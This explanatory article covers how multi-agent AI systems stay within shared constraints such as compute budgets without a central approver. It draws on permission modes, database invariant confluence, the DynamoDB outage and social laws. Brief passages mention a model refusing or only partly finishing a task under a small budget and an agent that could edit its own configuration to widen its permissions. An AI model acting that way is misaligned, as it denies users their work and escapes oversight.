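# How multi-agent AI systems can choose actions under shared constraints without a central approver

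## What it means to act without an approver

A multi-agent AI system is a group of programs that act in the same environment, each making at least some of its own decisions. A software team may run several coding agents on one codebase, and a company may give its finance, personnel and IT departments an agent each. These agents often share resources, such as money, computing time or the right to change a file, and their combined actions have to stay within some limit. One way to stay within it is to have a single person or program approve or reject every proposed action. Another is to give all the agents the same constraints in advance and let each choose for itself. Economists, control engineers and computer scientists studied the choice between these approaches long before language models existed.

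### Agents, joint actions and shared constraints

An agent is a program that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) defines a language-model agent in nearly the same way, as a large language model plus software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds observations back to it. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) uses a broader definition that includes any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, even one without tools. The narrower definition is more useful for questions of approval, since a component that only writes text does little that anyone would need to approve.

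A joint action is the combination of what all the agents do at one time, and a shared constraint is a condition on that combination. Suppose that four agents, which between them write code, test it, analyse data and keep the documentation, share a budget of 100 compute units a day, a unit being some fixed amount of machine time. If x₁ to x₄ stand for the units that each agent uses in a day, the joint action is the list (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) and the shared constraint is

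x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ ≤ 100.

Whether an agent that uses 30 units breaks this constraint depends on how much the other three use, so the constraint is coupled. A separable constraint, such as a rule that each agent may write only to its own folder, holds whenever every agent follows its own part.

A central approver is a person or program that must say yes before an agent may carry out an action.

### Rule-setter, approver, orchestrator and monitor

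Four different jobs are called control. The rule-setter writes the constraints in advance but does not decide on individual actions. The approver allows or forbids individual actions before they happen. The orchestrator divides the work and assigns the pieces, and does not need the power to forbid actions. The monitor reviews what the agents did and may undo it or impose a penalty.

One person or program can hold several of these jobs at once, so they are easy to confuse. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for an experimental feature of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, illustrates the differences. One session, the team lead, is an orchestrator because it creates tasks and assigns them to other sessions, the teammates. But the human user is the approver. When a teammate needs permission for an action, the prompt appears in the lead's window for the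 user to answer, and no teammate can answer on the user's behalf. A teammate in planning mode also sends the lead a request to approve its plan, but nobody reviews the plan at this step, because the software grants the request at once, "without the lead reviewing it". The manual also advises users who get too many prompts to pre-approve common operations before they start the team. A user who does this becomes the rule-setter for those operations instead of their approver.

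An approver and a monitor differ in when they intervene. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that surrounds language models, describes approval before execution, review after execution, and escalation triggers, which let an agent run freely until a risk signal appears, such as an irreversible operation or low confidence, and then halt it for a human. The distinction blurs a little in practice, because if the agent must wait for the review before it commits its results, the reviewer is approving the commit. Monitoring also doesn't have to be central. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) summarizes research on norms among software agents, which includes systems where a single authority enforces the norms, where a few policing agents do, and where the agents enforce them on themselves.

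A system can also have an approver under another name. Weber describes guardrail agents, which check the inputs and outputs of other agents against safety rules or access rights and block or modify whatever violates them. If every action must pass the guardrail, it is a central approver. Developers can add one to any design without changing the rest, so a diagram of who gives work to whom does not show whether an approver exists.

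A system without an approver can still have the other three roles, with one rule-setter, one orchestrator and one monitor, and it may be quite strict. For this reason, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, treat rules and autonomy as separate properties. Rules fix what agents may do and what follows a violation, while autonomy means that the agents remain the main decision-makers. They suggest that autonomy could be adjusted by changing the size of the set of permitted actions or the frequency of audits. The rule-setter controls the first and the monitor controls the second.

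### The range of arrangements

Systems differ in how often their agents must ask before acting. Four designs cover most of the range: approval of every action, approval of some actions, free choice within limits that software enforces, and free choice within limits that the agents merely know about. To compare them, suppose that by mid-afternoon the four agents have used 70 of their 100 units. The testing agent wants to run a test suite, and within the same minute the data agent wants to start an analysis. Each job needs 20 units. Either one fits, but together they would bring the total to 110.

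When every action needs approval, both requests go to the approver. It approves the test suite, which brings the total to 90, and refuses the analysis or postpones it until tomorrow. Because it can compare the two proposals, it could equally have chosen the analysis instead. But every job has to wait for an answer, even one that uses a single unit. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares 15 systems that ask a human while the agent is running. Most of them ask about one command or call at a time, and the restricted mode of Google's Gemini CLI prompts on every action. Some also accept answers other than yes or no. For example, LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the user change an action's parameters before approving it, so an approver could let the analysis run with 10 units instead of 20.

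The approver need not be human. In Claude Code's auto mode, now the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions, a second model reviews actions in the user's place, according to Anthropic's documentation of permission modes. If that review runs on a server and the server returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action. The second model fits the definition of a central approver, so a user who no longer sees prompts may still have one. Some actions skip its review, though, so auto mode strictly belongs in the category of approval of some actions.

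That second arrangement exists mostly because people tire of approving actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) uses the term "approval fatigue" for users clicking "approve" by reflex when they face too many prompts. It describes a remedy in which deny rules first block dangerous actions, allow rules then let low-risk actions through, and a human decides the rest. Actions are sorted by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a similar division on a scientific computing platform, where an agent may edit files in the user's own workflow and data directories without asking but needs the user's confirmation to write elsewhere in the home directory or submit any workflow. The developers require confirmation for writes outside those directories because an agent could otherwise change its permissions by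 editing its own configuration. The arrangement is less reliable when the agent itself has to judge which actions need approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) lists as an open problem how an agent can reliably know when to ask.

In the compute example, the rule-setter might let jobs of up to 5 units run freely and send larger ones to the approver. The approver then approves the test suite and rejects the analysis, which leaves the total at 90. If three agents each start a 5-unit job, the total reaches 105 although no agent broke a rule. A threshold on single jobs does not cap their sum, so an approver who wants to keep the total within budget has to reserve some units for the jobs it will never see.

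When limits are enforced, an agent can act without asking for approval. Claude Code's "dontAsk" mode works this way. The software normally checks an action against deny rules, the current mode and allow rules, then passes any action they don't settle to a function that decides. According to Anthropic's documentation, dontAsk mode skips that last step and denies the action, so the agent can choose freely, but only among actions that someone permitted beforehand. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction in its scale of autonomy. At level A2, an agent takes a consequential action only after human approval or an equivalent confirmation, while at A3 it acts alone "within a bounded authority envelope".

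A shared budget needs a meter because a list of permitted actions cannot express it. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) demonstrates one for Anthropic's hosted agents. The platform adds up the cost of every thread in a session, including those of subagents, and pauses the session when the total reaches the cap, keeping its files and conversation intact. In the demonstration, Avilla set the cap at 10 cents and the session stopped at 12 cents. The platform checks the total between model requests, so the request that exceeds the cap still finishes. The four agents would face the same problem. If their meter counts only finished jobs, the test suite and the analysis both run, and everything stops at 110 units. If it reserves units before a job starts, the later of the two jobs cannot start and the total stays within the limit.

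A meter that reserves budget in advance is close to being an approver, because all four agents depend on a program that must clear each action first. The meter applies only one fixed check and cannot weigh the analysis against the test suite. If the rule-setter divides the budget into separate allowances, each agent's own software can do the counting, and the agents no longer depend on a shared meter.

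In the last arrangement, the agents are told the limit, but nothing enforces it. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that works this way for a single agent. The developer sets a number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes), and the model receives a running countdown, which it uses to pace itself. Anthropic calls the budget a "soft hint, not a hard cap", and the model may overrun it when stopping mid-action would do more harm than finishing. A separate setting imposes a hard ceiling on each request. The hint alone can make a model refuse a task or deliver only part of it if the budget is far too small.

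Suppose the testing agent and the data agent each see that 30 units remain. Each has a job that needs 20, so both start. The total rises to 110 although both agents meant to comply, and only the monitor can detect the overrun. A countdown that updated as soon as the test suite began would have shown the data agent 10 units, and the agent might then have waited, but nothing would have forced it to.

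*Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) sets out the older terms that researchers on software norms use for the difference. "Regimentation" means using a mechanism to make violations impossible, while "enforcement" means reacting to a violation after it is detected. What most people would call an enforced limit is therefore a regimented one in this vocabulary. The paper adds that regimenting all actions is often difficult or impossible, which is one reason agents so often work under a mixture of hard caps on some things, stated expectations about others, and someone who looks at the results.

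### How language-model agents are organised in 2026

Weber distinguishes several designs. In an orchestrator-worker system, a central agent splits a task into parts and hands them to specialised workers. A planner-executor system adds feedback, so the planner can revise the plan and delegate again. In a peer-to-peer system, no agent is in charge, and the agents divide the task through a shared blackboard, votes or auctions. Weber reports that central designs dominated in 2025, though the evidence is published case studies from one development platform. The coding agents of four major providers share one design, in which a model repeatedly reasons, calls a tool and looks at the result, and can hand parts of the work to subagents.

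The 100-unit budget best fits a case that Reid and colleagues describe, in which each agent has its own ongoing task, perhaps one agent per department. There is no common job for an orchestrator to divide, but the agents may still get in each other's way over limited resources, even though nobody has told them to compete.

Many current systems mix the forms. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes hybrids that set strategy centrally but let lower-level agents decide how to carry it out. In Claude Code's teams, for example, the lead creates the tasks, but teammates message each other directly and can claim the next task on their own when they finish one. A file lock prevents two teammates from claiming the same task. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that Cursor, which makes a code editor, switched from agents of equal status to planners and workers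 after the earlier arrangement became very slow.

The user's role has also shifted from approver to monitor. In Weber's survey of 22 systems, vendors used "copilot" for products in which the user confirms single steps. The newer label "agent" arrived with products that plan and execute many steps and show the user only the outcome. Weber calls the sample illustrative and relied partly on vendors' own descriptions. The finding also doesn't fit every setting equally well. For example, a Claude Code user in Manual mode still answers a prompt before most edits and commands.

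### Two meanings of "stable"

An arrangement without an approver has to be stable to be of much use. Stability can mean that the agents' choices settle down, with each adjusting to the others until nobody changes course any more. It can also mean that the agents have reason to keep to the limits, because none of them would do better by going over. Reid and colleagues describe a failure of each kind. In dynamical instability, agents keep adapting to one another's changing behaviour until a pattern that used to work breaks down. In mixed motive dynamics, each agent pursues an individually rational objective and the joint result is poor, even inside a single organisation.

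Either kind of stability can exist without the other. Suppose the four agents know the limit is 100 units, nothing enforces it, and each used 20 units yesterday, for a total of 80. Every agent sees that 20 units went unused and raises its own use by half of that gap, to 30, which brings the total to 120. The total is now 20 over the limit, so every agent cuts its use by half of the excess, and the total returns to 80. In general, a total of T becomes T + 4 × ½ × (100 − T) = 200 − T, so the total keeps alternating between 80 and 120, even though all four agents aim for 100 and none is cheating. If each agent had corrected by a quarter of the gap instead, the total would have reached 100 in one day.

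Now suppose the four agents have settled at 25 units each. The testing agent could finish its work sooner with 40. If nothing monitors or limits use, it has a reason to take 40, which raises the total to 115. A hard cap would stop the testing agent at the limit, but agents that overcorrect would plan no better for the next day.

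## Constraints an agent can check alone and constraints that bind agents together

An agent can check by itself whether it is staying in its own folder. With a shared compute budget, an agent can read the meter, correctly calculate that its next action fits, act immediately, and still help exceed the limit, because other agents may be doing the same.

### Separable and coupled constraints

A constraint on n agents picks out a set C of permitted joint actions. The constraint is separable if C is a product of individual sets,

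C = C₁ × C₂ × … × Cₙ,

so that a joint action (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) belongs to C exactly when x₁ belongs to C₁, x₂ belongs to C₂, and so on. Any other constraint is coupled.

A constraint can be tested for separability by combining one agent's action from one permitted joint action with the other agents' actions from another. If C is a product, the mixture always belongs to C. This holds for the folder rule. The budget fails the test because (70, 10, 10, 10) and (10, 70, 10, 10) each add up to 100, but combining the coding agent's 70 units from the first with the other agents' units from the second gives (70, 70, 10, 10), which adds up to 160.

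No set of individual limits describes the budget exactly. A rule-setter can still choose limits that guarantee the agents stay within it, such as a quota of 25 units each, but this quota forbids the allocation (70, 10, 10, 10), which the budget allows.

### How two correct checks can break a limit

Suppose the agents have used 60 of the 100 units, and the testing agent and the data agent each have a job that needs 30. The testing agent reads the meter and computes 60 + 30 = 90, which is within the limit. Before the testing agent records its job, the data agent reads the same 60 and also gets 90. Both start their jobs, and the total reaches 60 + 30 + 30 = 120.

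Programmers call this a check-then-act failure. Each agent's check was correct when the agent made it, but the other agent was about to change the number the check relied on. A more capable model would not avoid the problem by calculating more carefully. Checking again doesn't help either if both agents do so before either has recorded anything.

A meter that reserves units before a job starts helps if it checks and reserves in one indivisible step. But the agents then have to take turns using the meter, and requiring this for every shared constraint would be wasteful. Database researchers have worked out when taking turns is necessary.

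### Invariant confluence

The traditional remedy in databases is serializability. The system lets operations overlap only if the result matches some order in which they could have run one at a time. This protects any rule that each operation respects when it runs alone. But operations have to wait for each other whenever they touch the same item and at least one of them changes it. Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014), in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, point out that many rules don't require so much waiting. For example, hundreds of people can repost the same message at once, and the order in which the reposts are counted doesn't matter.

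Their own criterion, invariant confluence, starts from an invariant, which is a condition on the stored data, such as "the recorded jobs use at most 100 units in total". A state is valid if it meets that condition. Each operation works on its own copy of the data, which may lag behind other copies. The copy need not be on a separate machine, and for a language-model agent, whatever it last read serves as its copy. An operation commits if it would leave its copy valid and aborts otherwise.

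Later, the copies merge. In the simplest version, the merged state contains everything that any copy recorded. But if each copy stored only a running total and the latest total replaced the earlier one, both agents would write 90, and the merged record would show 90, omitting 30 of the 120 units. Databases can avoid this "lost update" by recording every increment separately.

A state is reachable if operations and merges can lead to it from a valid starting state without passing through an invalid one. A set of operations is invariant confluent with respect to an invariant I if

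I(D₁ ⊔ D₂) is true for all reachable states D₁ and D₂ with a common ancestor,

where ⊔ stands for merging, and a common ancestor is an earlier state from which both copies developed. In the budget example, the ancestor records 60 units. Each copy adds a different 30-unit job and stays valid at 90, but the merged state records 120. One such pair is enough to fail the test.

Bailis and colleagues prove that invariant confluence is necessary and sufficient for safe execution without coordination, meaning that each operation can finish without waiting for another. The theorem includes three guarantees that rule out trivial solutions. Every copy of the data must always be valid, all copies must eventually become identical, and every operation must commit unless it aborts itself or would make the copy it runs on invalid.

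Sufficiency is easier to prove. Each copy can check its own operations, which keeps it valid between merges. If the operations are invariant confluent, then by definition merging two such copies gives another valid state, so no sequence of operations and merges can reach an invalid one.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that two reachable states are valid but their merge is not, and that the operations leading to each state run on separate servers that have lost their connection. Neither server can detect whether the other is idle, so each has to commit its locally valid operations. When the connection returns, the copies have to merge, and the result breaks the invariant. The system can avoid this only by making an operation wait, refusing one that looked valid, or leaving the copies permanently different. Otherwise it has to accept the violation.

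The proof shows that a violation can happen but doesn't show that violations are common. For example, two agents that work at different hours could share a budget for months without one.

### Which operations pass

Whether an agent can check a constraint alone depends on both the constraint and the operation. For example, an account holds 100 dollars and must not fall below zero. Agents with separate copies of the account can each approve deposits alone, because merging the deposits only raises the balance. Withdrawals require coordination, because if two agents each approve a withdrawal of 60 dollars, each copy shows 40 dollars left, but the merged balance is −20 dollars.

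Agents can choose unique names without consulting each other if each has its own set of names to draw from. Suppose every employee in a payroll system needs a unique number. If one copy of the system gives number 5 to Stan and another gives it to Mary, each copy is valid but the merged one isn't. Copies therefore can't safely choose specific numbers independently, but each can generate any unused number from its own range. Coding agents could do the same for branch names, with the testing agent starting every name with "test-" and the data agent with "data-". Someone has to assign the ranges or prefixes beforehand.

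When records must refer to other records, the need for coordination depends on whether an operation adds or deletes. For example, a database may require every employee record to refer to an existing department. A copy of the database can add an employee without checking with the others, because merging copies doesn't remove a department. It can't safely delete a department this way, because another copy may be adding an employee to it at that moment.

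| Rule | Operation | Safe without coordination? |
|---|---|---|
| Balance must not fall below zero | Deposit | Yes |
| Balance must not fall below zero | Withdraw | No |
| Total use must not exceed 100 units | Claim units | No |
| Total use must not exceed 100 units | Return unused units | Yes |
| Names must be unique | Choose a specific name | No |
| Names must be unique | Generate any unused name from one's own range | Yes |
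| Every reference must point to an existing record | Add a record with a reference | Yes |
| Every reference must point to an existing record | Delete a record that others may refer to | No |
| Every reference must point to an existing record | Delete a record together with everything that refers to it | Yes |

Agents can share a resource and still have separable constraints. If four agents can only make deposits into one account, they all change the same balance, but any deposit is safe alongside any other, so the set of safe joint deposits is the product of the agents' individual sets of safe deposits. Whether a shared resource needs an approver, or even a meter, therefore depends on what the agents can do to it.

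### What avoiding coordination gains

Bailis and colleagues applied the test to TPC-C, a standard database benchmark modelled on a wholesale supplier's orders. Ten of its twelve invariants passed. Most of the ten require totals to match the entries they sum, and the others require related records to agree. The two that failed require order numbers to be sequential within each district, so the numbers must be assigned one at a time.

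They then built a prototype that satisfied all twelve constraints. It gives each new order a temporary unique number, does nearly all the work under that number, and takes the sequential number at the last moment from a counter on a single server. The remaining coordination happens within individual servers. The prototype processed 12.7 million New-Order transactions a second on 200 servers, 25 times the earlier result.

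The earlier systems ran on different hardware, so a test on eight servers gives a fairer comparison. In that test, the prototype reached 640,000 transactions a second, while conventional locking in the same software levelled off at 40,000. Locking reached 87,000 when the load was spread over more warehouses and fewer transactions competed for the same records.

The share of ten in twelve is not a reliable estimate for agents' constraints. Bailis and colleagues examined fourteen other database workloads and found no relevant invariants in nine of them, though they think the specifications were probably incomplete.

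Agents are also far slower than database transactions, so waiting for one to finish can take much longer. If conflicting operations take d seconds each and must run one at a time, at most 1/d of them can finish per second. That limit is a thousand per second for transactions that take a millisecond, but only two per hour for agents that each lock a shared file for half an hour. *CoAgent* (2026), which adapts database methods to language-model agents, notes that agents may run for hours or even days. The trick with the order numbers is therefore especially useful for agents. In the budget example, the testing agent could reserve its 30 units in a fraction of a second and then run its job without making other agents wait.

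### Later refinements

In the 2014 analysis, people classified each pair of rule and operation by hand. Whittaker and Hellerstein (2018) set out to automate this in *Interactive Checks for Coordination Avoidance*, although no program can decide invariant confluence in every case. Earlier checkers tested only whether merging any two valid states gives a valid state. Passing this test proves invariant confluence, but a system may fail it because of states that never occur. In one of their examples, a state is a pair of numbers (x, y) that starts at (0, 0), the rule is that xy must not be positive, and merging two states keeps the larger x and the larger y. The valid states (−1, 1) and (1, −1) merge into (1, 1), which breaks the rule. But if operations can only raise x and lower y, the system never reaches (−1, 1) and is safe. Their tool shows such a pair of states to the programmer, who says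 whether they can occur.

They also found a compromise for systems that fail the test. It divides the valid states into segments and permits certain operations in each. Servers work independently within a segment, and all of them pause and merge before an operation that the segment does not permit. For a counter that must stay at or above zero, increments run locally and every decrement triggers a pause. On workloads that rarely need a pause, this achieved 10 to 100 times the throughput of full coordination. In this form, it would do little for the compute budget, because agents could return units without a pause, but they mostly claim units, and every claim would make all of them pause.

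*Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) places invariant confluence within a more general theory, in which a system needs coordination when it must make an irrevocable choice that rules out other permitted outcomes. In an election, an official can report "no majority yet" while ballots arrive, because any later result only adds to that report. To declare the result final, the official has to close the polls and rule out further ballots. When two copies could assign the same number to different people, Hellerstein gives three options: reserving numbers in advance, rejecting one of the assignments, or weakening the rule against duplicates.

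### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

A check-then-act failure caused one of the larger cloud outages of 2025. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October, customers could no longer open new connections to DynamoDB, Amazon's cloud database, in its Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to automated workers that maintain the service's DNS records, the directory entries that translate its name into network addresses. The workers were ordinary programs, not language-model agents, but they changed a shared record without a central approver.

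A program called the DNS Planner regularly produces a new plan, which lists the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, the DNS Enactor, apply these plans independently, so updates continue if one fails. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then applies the plan to the service's addresses one at a time.

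That night, one Enactor met unusually long delays and had to retry several updates. Meanwhile, the Planner kept producing plans, and another Enactor applied one of the newest to every address. The faster Enactor then started a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. At the same time, the delayed Enactor, relying on a check that had been correct at the start but was now out of date, replaced the newer plan at the main regional address with its old one. The clean-up then deleted that old plan, which was now live, and this removed all the network addresses for the region. No Enactor could apply another plan after that, so engineers had to repair the system by hand.

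Each Enactor ran its updates as transactions, so two Enactors could not leave an address with a mixture of two plans. But they compared the ages of the plans before the transaction instead of inside it. If the comparison had been part of the write, it would have rejected the old plan however long the delay. The clean-up added another error, also shown in the table above, by deleting a record while something still referred to it.

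AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and promised to fix the race condition and add protections against incorrect plans before restarting them. Language-model agents are more exposed to this kind of failure because an Enactor normally finishes quickly, while an agent may spend many minutes reasoning about a file it read at the start.

### When nobody has listed the rules or the actions

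The main objection to using invariant confluence for language-model agents is that it needs written invariants and known operations. An agent with command-line access can do almost anything, and nobody writes down every property a codebase should keep. Bailis and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis protects only the invariants someone supplies. If those invariants are wrong or incomplete, a system that passes the test may still produce wrong results.

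Suppose the coding agent renames a function in its own folder while the testing agent, in its own folder, writes a test that calls the function by its old name. Both agents obey the folder rule and neither overwrites the other's work, but the test fails. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) identifies further sources of conflict, including prompts, memory, tool budgets and effects on outside services. *CoAgent* adds that the classical methods assume plain data that the system can read, hold back and overwrite at will. An agent's actions often change things that the system can't handle this way.

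A system can partly meet this objection by treating every unfamiliar combination of rule and operation as unsafe and coordinating it. This makes agents wait unnecessarily but doesn't break the stated rules, and the rule-setter can exempt more combinations as people analyse them. Where the rules are unwritten, serializability is the natural fallback, because it requires only that each job leave things in order when it runs alone. If the testing agent had started after the coding agent finished, it would have read the new function name.

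According to *CoAgent*, existing systems run one agent at a time, divide the files among the agents beforehand, or give each agent a copy of everything and merge the copies at the end. Running one agent at a time gives serializability but loses the benefit of having several. Dividing the files creates a separable constraint on what agents write, but it doesn't prevent the conflict over the renamed function, because the testing agent also depends on what it reads. Merging copies also misses this conflict if the merge only compares text, because the two agents changed different files.

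A rule-setter can also limit agents to a few well-defined tools, even if their reasoning is open-ended. If agents can obtain computing time only through a function that reserves units, then that function is the only operation to analyse for the budget. The same approach works for names, database records and payments. It doesn't work for a general command line, or for a requirement such as "the program should still make sense", which no tool checks completely.

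*Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) borrows a safeguard from the way processors keep their memory caches in agreement. Only one agent at a time may hold the right to change a shared document, version numbers only go up, and no agent may reason from a copy more than a fixed number of steps out of date. Parakhin checked these properties in a formal model with three agents, and the reported cost savings come from simulations without language models. The limit on outdated copies would not have kept the agents within budget, since both agents' copies were current when they read 60. Letting only one agent at a time hold the right to update the meter would have, provided the agent held that right from the check until it recorded the job.

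### Allowing violations and repairing them

Agents can also skip coordination and repair the result when they break a constraint. This can take less time. Suppose that coordination adds 2 minutes to every job, and that without it 3 jobs in 100 collide and take 20 minutes each to redo. Over 100 jobs, coordination takes 200 minutes and repair takes 60. Cursor made a similar choice when it tolerated a small error rate among its coding agents.

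In the theory, repair is a special kind of merge. If the merged state records 120 units, the merge could cancel the later job and return to 90. Merging then always gives a valid state, but an agent's permission to proceed becomes provisional. The repair also has to come in time. Cancelling a job before either has started restores the budget completely, but once both have finished, the computing time is gone.

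*CoAgent* registers an inverse for each write before the write runs. For example, when an agent changes the configuration of a computer cluster, the system saves the old configuration so it can restore it. If two writes happened in the wrong order, the system can undo and reorder them without calling a language model.

Some actions cannot be undone. *Atomix* (2026), a system that applies transactions to agents' tool calls, gives the example of sending an email. Restoring the agent to an earlier checkpoint resets its memory but does not unsend the email, and a later correction does not undo the recipient having read it. Publishing a password and deleting a file that has no backup are also irreversible.

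A reversible change can cause harm that continues after the change is reversed. In the DynamoDB outage, engineers had restored the DNS information by 2:25 a.m., less than three hours after the failure. But Amazon's service for renting virtual machines depended on DynamoDB to keep track of its physical servers, and while the DNS record was empty, many of those servers lost the registration they needed to accept new machines. According to AWS, launches of new machines did not fully return to normal until 1:50 p.m.

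The usual compromise is to let agents make reversible changes freely and hold back the rest. *Cordon* (2026) records local changes so that it can undo them, but holds effects on the outside world until the whole task passes validation. It no longer treats those effects as recoverable once it releases them. *Atomix* also delays irreversible actions until earlier conflicting work has finished. In a test with emails and similar sends, it released all 500 valid ones and none of the 500 invalid ones. An agent still has to wait to send an email, but it can edit files in the meantime.

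## Rules and quotas fixed in advance

Agents can avoid both waiting and repair if each keeps to a narrower set of actions. The rule-setter replaces the shared constraint with a separate rule for each agent, strict enough that no combination of permitted actions can break the original constraint. But these rules also exclude some safe combinations.

### Right of way

In the smallest example, two agents can each go or wait, and the constraint forbids only both going. Two cars at a one-lane bridge face this constraint, as do the testing agent and the data agent when 30 units of the budget remain and each has a job that needs 20. The three safe joint actions are (go, wait), (wait, go) and (wait, wait).

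If the agents can't communicate, each needs its own set of permitted actions, and every combination of choices from the two sets has to be safe. The sets can't both contain "go", so one agent must always wait. The least restrictive rule lets the testing agent choose freely and makes the data agent wait. This allows (go, wait) and (wait, wait) but rules out (wait, go). Letting the data agent choose freely and making the testing agent wait rules out (go, wait) instead.

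Individual rules exclude some safe joint actions under every coupled constraint, because the rules always permit a product of the agents' action sets and the safe joint actions don't form such a product. The loss can grow with the number of agents. If four agents share the bridge and at most one may go, there are five safe joint actions, since either no agent goes or exactly one of the four does. Only one agent can have "go" in its set, so the rules permit just two of the five, in which that agent goes or no one does.

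The rule-setter could assign turns by the clock, giving the testing agent the even hours and the data agent the odd ones. Both would then get a turn without exchanging messages, but each would have to wait for its hour even when the other had nothing to do.

The agent with the right of way can also plan on going, but a looser rule may mean it no longer can. *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 2000) describes a similar two-agent case, in which an agent reaches its goal by either waiting or going, provided the two agents don't clash. If both may choose freely, each can still rely on waiting, but the agent that could previously go whenever it liked can no longer rely on going.

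### Social laws

Computer scientists call restrictions of this kind social laws. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, had in mind settings such as a planned building at Stanford with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different person. No single programmer could foresee every encounter. Requests might overwhelm a central controller if the robots had to consult it whenever they met, and negotiating at every step would be slow. A rule such as "keep to the right" prevents head-on collisions without a controller or negotiation.

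In their formal model, a social law is a list of pairs (a, φ), each of which forbids action a in any state where condition φ is true. The rule-setter also names some focal states, states that an agent may need to start from or reach. A law is useful if, for any two focal states s₁ and s₂, an agent in s₁ has a legal plan that is certain to reach s₂, whatever the other agents do within the law. Each extra prohibition helps an agent plan by making the other agents more predictable, but it also removes actions that the plan might need. A law that forbids all movement prevents every collision but isn't useful.

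Shoham and Tennenholtz tried the idea on a grid of n × n points with m robots. At each step a robot moves to a neighbouring point or stays put, and two robots collide if they are at the same point. Their first law works even if the robots can't sense each other. All the robots keep moving along one closed path that passes through every point. They never collide because they move at the same pace, but a robot may have to travel almost the whole path to reach a neighbouring point, which takes nearly 10,000 steps on a 100 × 100 grid.

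The second law assumes that a robot can sense others one step away and that the robots are few, with m at most on the order of √n. It works as follows:

- A coarser grid of one-way streets lies over the original one and divides it into blocks of 2m × 2m points. Neighbouring streets run in opposite directions.
- The first robot to arrive at a junction goes first. If two arrive together, the one travelling along a column has priority.
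- A robot may turn only a small, fixed number of times before it enters a block.
- Inside a block, every robot enters by the same route, has a fixed number of steps in which it can visit any point there, and leaves by the same exit.

Under this law, a robot that would need t steps alone can reach its goal in t + 2n + o(n) steps, where o(n) is a term that becomes negligible compared with n as the grid grows. A goal n steps away therefore takes about 3n steps, while the snake path may take about n². The robots can also still choose their destinations and the order in which they visit them.

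Much of the extra time comes from a compulsory wait inside each block. The wait saves energy, because a robot uses more energy when it starts from rest. If the first step after a stop takes c times as long as a normal step, dropping the wait reduces a robot's total time to about ct, where t is the time it would need alone. Shoham and Tennenholtz infer that robots that accelerate easily may be more useful than a sophisticated communication scheme.

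They designed these traffic laws by hand. Finding a useful law automatically is NP-complete, meaning that a proposed solution is quick to check but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Their proof encodes the standard logic puzzle of choosing "true" or "false" for each variable so that every clause in a list holds. In the encoding, an action takes an agent past a clause only if the law forbids the opposite action, so choosing what to forbid amounts to solving the puzzle.

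The search becomes manageable when the system has more structure, for example when an agent's state splits into separate components, such as its position and the angle of its arm, and only a few laws affect each. A slow search may also be acceptable because the rule-setter runs it only once, before the agents start. The theory assumes that every agent obeys the laws, an assumption Tennenholtz (1998) later questioned for agents built by different designers.

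### When actions can fail

A useful law has to work in every case, however unlikely. Coen argued in *Non-Deterministic Social Laws* that this makes laws too restrictive when the probability of a conflict is acceptably small. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to agents whose actions succeed only with some probability and which collect rewards instead of pursuing fixed goals.

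The method starts with a simplified world for each agent, called the single-agent projection, in which every other agent follows a fixed default behaviour, usually doing nothing. This makes planning much easier. Four agents with ten actions each have 10,000 joint actions, but each agent has only ten to consider in its own projection. Eᵢ is the reward that agent i can expect from its best plan in its projection.

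In the real world, all the agents carry out such plans at once and may get in each other's way. The system is α-robust if every agent still receives at least

α · Eᵢ,

whichever of their optimal plans the agents happen to follow. Here α is a number above 0 and at most 1, and a value of 1 means that the agents lose nothing by planning as if they were alone.

To find the highest valid α, Fernandez and colleagues first solve each agent's simplified problem and list the actions that are optimal in each state. For each agent i, they then find the combination of all agents' listed actions that gives agent i the lowest expected reward, Fᵢ. The highest valid α is the smallest of the ratios Fᵢ/Eᵢ.

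On a 2 × 2 grid, a law can guarantee two agents a reward that neither could be sure of without it. A blue agent starts in the northwest and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the southeast, while a red agent starts in the southeast and earns 1 for reaching the northwest. If they land on the same square, both get nothing. Each has two shortest routes, one through each of the remaining corners, and they collide if they choose the same corner. Without a law, neither can guarantee itself more than 0. If the law permits only clockwise moves, blue goes through the northeast and red through the southwest, and both are certain to earn 1. The law also excludes the other safe pair of routes, in which both agents move anticlockwise, but neither agent loses any reward as a result.

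Stricter laws can also reduce the rewards. With a speed limit of 10 miles per hour, cars rarely interfere with each other, so α is high. But even a car alone on the road takes a long time, so E is low. Suppose this law gives α = 0.9 and E = 10, while a looser one gives α = 0.6 and E = 14. The strict law guarantees 9 and the loose one 8.4. If the looser law had α = 0.7, it would guarantee 9.8 and be the better choice.

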